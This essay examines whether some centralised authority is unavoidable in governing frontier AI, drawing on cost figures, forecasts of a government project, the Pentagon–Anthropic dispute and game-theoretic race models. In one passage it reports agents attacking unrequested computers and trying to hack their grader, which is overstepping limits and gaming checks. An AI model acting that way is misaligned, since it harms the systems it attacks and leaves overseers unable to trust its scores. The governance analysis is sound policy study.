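# Whether Some Centralised Coordination Is Unavoidable in Governing Advanced AI

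## What "centralised coordination" and "unavoidable" mean

AI governance is the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about how many organisations should control the most advanced systems. Some want several independent developers, so that no company or government gains too much power. Others reply that some centralised coordination is unavoidable, by which they mean that several developers would still need some authority above them, and so would every other way of organising the work.

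### Who builds frontier AI, and what people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few American companies lead it in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. But China has more contenders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories.

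Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the best of these models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. In October, it put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

Many people in the industry expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, before 2030. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such work. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process has started across the industry and could move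 faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them.

Other people worry more about whoever would control such systems. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a lone project would gain power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and no competitor would push it to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. It would also be closer to the government, because one project can get more of a president's attention than each of five could. At the extreme, a small group could seize permanent control. This literature uses the term "decisive strategic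 advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else.

In July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry bodies made a commercial version of the same argument in an open letter supporting open-weight models. They wrote that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands" (reprinted by IT-Online in *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026). Companies that propose to restrain themselves together face the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race.

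The claim that centralised coordination is unavoidable responds to those who want many developers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping. If they are right about the pressure, having more developers means more parties under it, which strengthens the case for coordination from above. Even Forethought, whose best guess is that merging the Western projects would do net harm, suggests that a central body could approve the training of much more capable models, but it presents this as one option among others, not as a necessity.

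Some people reject the premise that advanced AI should be governed. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a nationalist "tech right" that wants it free of regulation.

### Coordination and centralisation

Coordination means that several actors adjust their actions in response to one another, with or without an authority above them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example from hiring in which nobody gives orders. Candidates who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

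The standard definition of centralisation comes from Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020). In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, they define it as the degree to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues or technologies. They call this "not a binary choice", and place world trade high on the scale and environmental protection much lower. Later they define it more narrowly, as governance of an issue under the authority of one umbrella body, which is the far end of that scale. The first definition is more useful for AI because no existing international body comes close to meeting the second.

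The definition needs two adjustments to fit the present dispute. First, Cihon and colleagues had global institutions in mind, but a national regulator also centralises governance within its borders. Second, they wrote about governing AI, while Forethought, four years later, uses "centralizing" to mean merging the projects that build it. Someone can favour one kind of centralisation and oppose the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this distinction between institutions that govern frontier AI and projects that develop it.

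Under centralised oversight, one authority sets or enforces rules while many developers build. Under centralised development, only one project builds frontier AI. Rules can also exist without centralised oversight, as in polycentric governance, where several overlapping authorities make rules and none has the final word on everything.

### Six functions

A body can hold one function and leave the others alone, so it helps to ask about them separately.

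- Sharing information: the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
- Setting standards: six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on safety standards.
- Checking compliance: Anthropic has taken in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's and check whether it does what it has promised. This is one form of verification, the general name for ways in which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement.
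- Granting permission: under Forethought's suggestion, a developer would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.
- Controlling inputs: the main input is compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies.
- Building the system: *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a single project under the US government's direct control, and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

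These examples vary widely in how centralised they are. A hotline connects two parties and needs no authority above them. The Department of Commerce is a single authority, but only where American rules apply. The functions can also overlap. An agency that controls the supply of chips could make meeting a safety standard a condition of sale, and would then also be setting standards and granting permission.

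### Three senses of "unavoidable"

In the first sense, "unavoidable" is a prediction that centralisation will happen whatever anyone prefers. Forethought considers three arguments for this prediction and finds none of them convincing. They are based on the rising cost of training, the chance that the leader's advantage becomes permanent, and governments' interest in national security.

The second sense is necessity for a goal, meaning that no acceptable outcome is possible without centralisation, even if centralisation never happens. This sense is incomplete until somebody names the goal. A person who most fears losing control of AI and a person who most fears dictatorship will disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. The first may think a central authority is indispensable, while the second may see that same authority as the outcome to prevent.

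The third sense is dependence, where even arrangements that look decentralised rely on a central authority. Amodei makes a limited claim of this sort, that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and "will require government support". Competition law is an obvious difficulty, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back what they sell. The Straits Times reported in *To slow down or not?* that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence in their safety. Both can be right, since Altman was talking about how companies could begin and Amodei about particular steps that go further.

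Evidence that centralisation is unavoidable in one sense is not evidence that it is unavoidable in another. If training became so expensive that only one project could pay for it, the prediction of centralisation would come true, but we would not learn whether three projects would have ended badly. Centralisation could also be necessary for safety and still not happen. Cihon and colleagues observe that some fragmentation will always persist in a world without a global government. If safety required complete worldwide centralisation of AI governance, their observation would give us reason to doubt that AI will be safe, but no reason to expect centralisation.

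Dependence is the easiest of the three to overstate. A contract between two AI companies depends on courts that can enforce it, but this shows only that the companies operate inside a state. Those courts do not set AI standards, inspect laboratories or license models. Showing that a dependence is absent also proves little. Even if Altman is right that companies can start without new law, what they achieve on their own may fall short of what safety requires.

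A similar mistake is to treat coordination as centralisation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion in which two researchers thought superintelligence might go well only with some kind of global treaty. A treaty is a form of coordination, but it does not have to be centralised. Its parties could create an agency with its own powers, or they could inspect one another without sharing an institution. The 1,171 employees likewise asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but they did not say that one body should hold those tools.

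### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak form of the claim is that one body must hold at least one of the six functions. The strong form is that one body must either build all frontier AI or license all of it. The strong form implies the weak one, but an argument for the weak form does not automatically support the strong one. Even the strong form does not require a single developer, because a licensing body can let every company that qualifies build frontier AI.

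Both forms need a stated scope. An American regulator is one body for American developers but one of many worldwide. Proving that each country needs a regulator would prove the weak form for each country, but it would not show that the world needs a single regulator.

The claim is also supposed to hold however the work is organised, under at least four arrangements: one company, several rivals, a state project and openly released models. If one company or one state project does all the building, the weak form is true by definition, because building is one of the functions and a single body already performs it. In those two cases, the claim is informative only if it concerns another function, such as checking the work, which someone other than the builder might have to do.

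The plainest test of the claim is a case with several rival developers, and the most awkward is openly released models. Xinhua reported in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) that the signatories of the July letter conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. No central body can license every user after release, but it could still act before release or regulate the chips that large-scale use requires. If its rules bound only closed developers, and open models continued to trail closed ones by the lag Epoch AI measured, open models would match the restricted capability within months.

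"Some centralised coordination is unavoidable" has two meanings, and both sides can exploit the ambiguity. It can mean that every arrangement must centralise some function, though which one may vary, perhaps permission in the case of rivals and chips in the case of open models. It can also mean that one particular function must be centralised under every arrangement. The second claim is much stronger, and an argument for the first does not establish it.

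Two invented cases illustrate the definitions. In one, three rival companies follow identical safety standards, with no authority above them. In the other, one regulator oversees thirty developers.

| Function | Three rivals, identical standards | One regulator, thirty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Company to company | Developers report to the regulator |
| Setting standards | Each company adopts the same text | The regulator |
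| Checking compliance | Each company checks itself or picks an auditor | The regulator |
| Granting permission | Each company decides for itself | The regulator, if the law requires licences |
| Controlling inputs | Chip makers and the market | Chip makers and the market |
| Building the system | Three companies | Thirty developers |

The three rivals have coordinated completely on standards but centralised nothing, because each holds its own copy of the rules and could change it at any time. If they could keep this up and the result were acceptable, the case would refute the weak form in the sense of necessity. It would not settle dependence, because a shared limit on the speed of development might still need the government's permission under competition law. The September accord is similar, though the president signed it along with the companies. It provides for no common government-appointed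 auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If the companies created one auditor with the power to fail any of them, checking would become centralised even though no state held the power.

The second case, with its thirty developers, is the more decentralised of the two in building, but its oversight is in one place. Whether it fits the strong form depends on the row for permission. A regulator that publishes standards and inspects laboratories fits the weak form. If no developer can train a frontier model without its permission, it fits the strong form, even if it never trains a model itself. But if ten of the thirty developers work in a country it cannot reach, it licenses only twenty, and the case does not meet the strong form.

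## Whether centralisation will happen whatever anyone prefers

Some people who favour a single Western AGI project argue that one is coming anyway, so it is best to start early on making it a good one. Forethought agrees that if a merger were certain, it would be better to shape it sooner, but doubts that it is certain. In an appendix, it responds to three arguments for certainty, all of which are about whether development will be centralised, not whether there will be a central regulator.

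### Rising costs

Each generation of frontier models costs more to develop than the last. The argument from scale is that this cost will eventually grow so large that the market can fund only one project, and the others will run out of money or merge. Forethought accepts that rising costs push towards fewer projects, but sees no reason why the number must fall to one.

Let C be what one project must spend in a year to stay at the frontier, and R the total that customers pay for frontier AI that year. Two equal projects would each receive R/2, so a second project is profitable when R/2 exceeds C. Suppose C is $10 billion and R is $25 billion. Two projects would each receive $12.5 billion and make a profit, but three would each receive about $8.3 billion and lose money. If C rises to $15 billion and R stays the same, even two projects lose money. Exactly one project can survive when R is between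 C and 2C.

Real figures allow a rough test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts Anthropic's at $17 billion. At that pace, their combined revenue over a full year gives an R of $108 billion. This is probably too low, because it leaves out Google, Meta and all other companies.

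C is harder to estimate. The cost of serving customers falls when a company has fewer of them, so it should not count as a fixed cost of staying at the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute went to training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, and that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total compute spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

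| What counts as C | C per year | R divided by C | Projects that could pay their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use (with serving costs taken out of R) | about $26 billion | 3.5 | Three |
| Anthropic's whole compute bill | about $40 billion | 2.7 | Two |
| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | about $50 billion | 2.2 | Two |
| All of Anthropic's operating costs | about $70 billion | 1.5 | One |
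| Anthropic's future bill under its five largest compute deals | about $103 billion | 1.0 | One |

The top row fits the argument best, though it leaves out researchers' salaries. The two rows that leave room for only one project are a less fair test for a second entrant, because one counts operating costs, including marketing and partners' fees that fall when sales fall, and the other compares future bills with present revenue. Still, the margin is not large. PYMNTS reported third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. Both companies are spending on models and capacity that will earn money later if there is enough demand.

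At today's revenue, only one project would survive only if the cost every frontier developer must pay exceeded $54 billion a year, about twice the figure in the top row. That cost would also have to stay above half of R as the market grows, and this year the market has grown faster than costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, while Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

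Even a project that fails the test may carry on. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of other businesses, and investors have been willing to fund losses. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judged from Anthropic's data-centre programme that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. A follower may also need a smaller C. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models. The rest went on things like experiments and synthetic data, and a competitor that learns what worked can skip some of that. Their evidence that followers save this way is inconclusive, since it covers only three companies. But China's six leading AI firms are still competing,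 even though they earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

Forethought adds that competition may produce enough innovation to repay the duplicated spending, and that antitrust law discourages monopoly. It also concedes that one project might be cheaper overall even when the market could support two. That would be a reason to want a merger, but companies do not always do what is cheapest overall.

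Older forecasts of rising costs also did not predict that only one developer would survive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions. Several organisations can afford a run costing more than a billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the most compute of five American frontier developers at the end of 2025, with about 28% of their total. The other four were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

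### A leader that pulls away

The second argument is that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, recursive self-improvement makes the leading project's lead grow instead of shrink, regardless of what customers pay. If nobody intervenes, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, however many other projects there are.

Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks that well-designed countermeasures could make it very small. It proposes three:

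- Outsiders would oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, so that it cannot seek influence by illegitimate means.
- The leader would have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it could neither hoard its capabilities nor charge monopoly prices.
- The leader would have to sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing work adjusted for better algorithms.

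Selling weights limits the leader's lead. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a rival who buys the older weights is about a year behind. If recursive self-improvement produces the same growth in a month, the rival is only a month behind, but the leader may achieve as much in that month as it once did in a year. The rule therefore limits the gap in capability, and nobody knows whether a tenfold gap is small enough to be safe. Selling weights also gives thieves more places to steal them from.

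All three measures need someone who can make the leader comply. A company about to gain an overwhelming advantage has little reason to sell its weights to rivals, and the rivals cannot force it to. The enforcer would have to act before the leader became too strong to restrain. So Forethought's best answer to the prediction of a single developer relies on centralised oversight by an authority with power over developers. The answer is good evidence against that prediction, but it is also some evidence that centralised oversight will be needed.

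No company is far ahead yet. According to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart and that the American lead over China is usually no more than six to twelve months. But a few months could be a large lead if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and the companies are trying to make that happen. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan based on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

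### A government project by 2028

The third argument is that officials will come to see AGI as decisive for national security, decide they cannot leave it to private companies, and combine the work into one project. Forethought accepts that the US government will want to be heavily involved. But governments can also get what they want through defence contracts and public-private partnerships, which keep several developers in place.

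In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that no private company could withstand Chinese espionage, and that no unelected chief executive should command a technology with such military power. He also thought regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week.

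Part of Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Forethought is about definitions. He did not insist on nationalisation. He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture set up by defence contracting. Forethought lists defence contracting among the alternatives to a single project. If any close contract counts as "The Project", his forecast is easy to fulfil and predicts little about centralisation, so whether the laboratories merge is a clearer test.

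In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project and found no merger of developers, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to start such a project. Both Dubach and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leave open whether the forecast will come true, because its deadline has not passed. As of December, there were still at least five separate American developers.

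Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change the mood in Washington. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July was a smaller shock of roughly that kind, and the president responded with a voluntary accord. This counts against the forecast, but not heavily, because Aschenbrenner also expected the government to be late and clumsy. He pointed out that more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt and a full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb.

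Meanwhile the state has built closer ties with the companies without merging them. It buys their models, offers voluntary testing before release, and works with several of them in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. It has also considered becoming a shareholder. In June Trump spoke of making the public partners in AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In July OpenAI suggested that the government take a 5% stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Such stakes would give the government a common interest in all the leading companies, but the companies would still compete with one another.

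### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how hard the state can press a company that remains privately owned. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

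The government first went much further. It banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic rents most of its chips, and much of that capacity comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are defence contractors. If strictly applied, such a ban could have cut off a frontier developer's compute without the government owning any shares in the company. In August the court called the record behind these actions "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. It found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

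On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a procurement law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when the military needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that the government may now be able to use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny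 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Yet on 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

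The case supports Forethought's view more than Aschenbrenner's. When the developer refused the government's terms, the government pushed it out of defence work instead of taking it over. It could do so because it had other suppliers. OpenAI works for the Pentagon and says that its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If only one company could build what the military needed, the government would lose far more by dropping it and would be more tempted to seize control.

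Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the government had the motive he predicted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, welcomed the ruling by saying that no private company would insert its opinions "in the chain of command". But BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that nine days earlier Michael had opposed both nationalising AI companies and taking stakes in them. Officials can want to control how the military uses AI without wanting to run the laboratories.

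### What a correct prediction would show

If there were a single project in 2028, the forecasters would have been right, but that wouldn't show that one project is better than several. If the government had created it, we would know that officials wanted it, but they could have been wrong. Aschenbrenner makes the same distinction in a heading, where he writes that the project is inevitable but that a good outcome is not.

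If a reliable prediction showed that nothing could prevent a single project, there would be little point in comparing it with several, and the effort should go into its design. That reasoning weakens quickly as the prediction becomes less certain. Suppose, with invented scores, that several projects are worth 10 points, a carefully designed single project 7 and a hasty one 2. If a merger is certain, preparing for it early raises the score from 2 to 7. But suppose the chance of a merger is only one in five, and early preparation guarantees a good design but also raises that chance to three in five. The expected score then falls slightly, from 8.4 to 8.2. People who tell officials that a merger is certain may help bring it about, in which case its arrival would be poor evidence that nobody could have prevented it.

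## Whether competition makes a common authority necessary

The most common argument that centralisation is necessary, whether or not it is coming, starts from competition between developers:

1. Safety costs time. A developer that tests a model thoroughly releases it later.
2. Being first pays. The earliest developer wins customers, investors and researchers, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage.
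3. No developer can slow down alone without losing ground.
4. Therefore only an authority that binds all developers can slow them.

Developers who cannot slow down alone might still agree to slow down together without an authority above them, so the conclusion follows from the three previous steps only if such agreements fail.

People in the industry made a large part of this argument in 2026. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement on competitive pressure, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. The signatories wanted mechanisms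 for slowing down later, but as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were not asking any company to slow down yet. Not all of them thought that a government had to act first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

In September Amodei turned the idea into a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this at once and asked governments to require it of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that a pause had made little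 sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early mathematical model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

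A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e points if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity, and nothing if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. It is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the chance that the AI works times the harm of seeing a rival succeed instead. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases lowering safety only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and if µ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses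 total safety. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
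| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took more risks.

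Merging teams lowers the risk, and so does reducing enmity between them. Halving enmity lowers the risk for five teams with no information from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, none of which requires an authority.

The model supports the claim that competing teams cut back on safety. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a common authority is necessary, because its teams choose only once and cannot make promises, notice when a rival breaks one, or respond. Real developers release AI systems every few months and watch each other closely.

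### Restraint without an enforcer

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two developers can make promises and respond to each other's choices. Each round, they choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets R points, and if both race, each gets P. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets the least. If they play only one round, racing earns a developer more points whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would prefer R.

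Repetition gives them something to lose. Suppose each developer paces until it notices that the other has raced, and then races for ever. Let k be the number of rounds before cheating comes to light, and let d be the discount factor, the value today of a point that arrives one round later. A cheat collects T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up the points, and multiplying each total by 1 − d to keep the expressions short, gives R for pacing and T − d^k(T − P) for cheating. Pacing is at least as good as cheating when

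d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If cheating is discovered after one round, the agreement holds as long as d is at least 0.5. If discovery takes three rounds, d must be at least about 0.79, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94.

So fast verification can replace an enforcer. If developers can quickly see that one of them has broken an agreement, each has a selfish reason to keep it, and nobody needs the power to punish. Someone still has to check, but that could be a single inspectorate, rival companies or several auditors, so the result does not show that checking must be centralised.

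The discount factor also depends on the chance that the game will continue. Suppose a round is a month and a developer values next month's profits at 99% of this month's. With the payoffs above, it would keep an agreement even if cheating took 68 months to discover. If there is also a 10% chance each month that the race ends and nobody earns anything more, the developer would keep the agreement only if cheating would be discovered within six months. With a 30% chance, the limit is one month. An agreement that works while superintelligence seems distant may therefore fail as superintelligence gets closer, unless verification becomes faster.

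The result fails if the race has a final winner. If the cheat has already won by the time anyone notices, the others can't punish it by racing in response. P becomes whatever the cheat receives per round after discovery. Once P is as large as R, the right-hand side reaches 1, and no developer is patient enough, since d is always below 1. The result also fails if everyone can foresee the last round. Nobody has a reason to pace in that round, so nobody has a reason to pace in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

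The case for an enforcer therefore depends largely on whether a secret lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage. If it could, developers need either verification that works within weeks or an enforcer who can physically stop a cheater. If AI leads remain temporary, as they have so far, the case is weaker. Cooperation is also harder to sustain with more developers, because all of them must meet the condition and the least patient one can wreck the agreement. If everyone punishes cheating by racing, that also hurts the developers who kept their word.

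Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed a more realistic version, in which two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

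Suppose two evenly matched firms would each see profits grow five percentage points a year faster by racing than by pacing. Both would still earn more by pacing if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year, or its equivalent. One firm could still break away, but when the risk is in a middle range, a credible public commitment might be enough to move both from racing to pacing. Faster safety research would make pacing more likely, though it could not by itself rule out a race.

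Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information increases the danger, because teams in their model choose only once and can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut their own safety. If firms can respond later, they can use that knowledge to deter rivals from breaking away. Frontier developers are closer to this second situation, so openness about unreleased models should usually help.

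### When regulation helps and when it hurts

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have studied AI races with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers need a number of rounds to reach a large final prize, and they also earn something in each round. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything.

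When the prize is close and dwarfs ordinary earnings, two thresholds matter. If everyone is unsafe, they all finish s times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. This is worse for them than everyone being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe conduct keeps spreading until p is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three ranges:

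- Below 0.33, speed is better for the developers as a group, and rules that slow them do harm.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off safe but drift into being unsafe, so regulation helps.
- Above 0.78, they choose safety without any rules.

With more than two developers, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and there is no longer a range in which developers choose safety on their own. Reciprocity, where a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, doesn't change these thresholds. It matters more in long races, where steady earnings outweigh the final prize. When monitoring is weak in such races, reciprocity can withstand unsafe conduct at lower levels of risk than unconditional safety can. Regulation can do harm in long races by discouraging useful risks. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary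 Game Theory* (2022), warns that punishing every unsafe developer regardless of circumstances can also suppress beneficial innovation in some short races.

These results are good reasons for caution about regulating ordinary AI products, but they are a poor guide to catastrophes, because welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff. At s = 1.5, accepting a 30% chance of disaster for the sake of speed increases welfare by this measure. That may be sensible if a disaster is a failed product, but not if it kills people who never joined the race. Counting their losses would lower the threshold at which regulation starts to help.

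Domingos and Han tested a similar race on human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses their game, each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after every round. Choosing unsafe development brought a larger reward in each round but raised the player's risk of losing everything at the end. Players copied their opponent's previous behaviour, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave like this, the developers who are behind pose the greatest threat to an agreement among the leaders.

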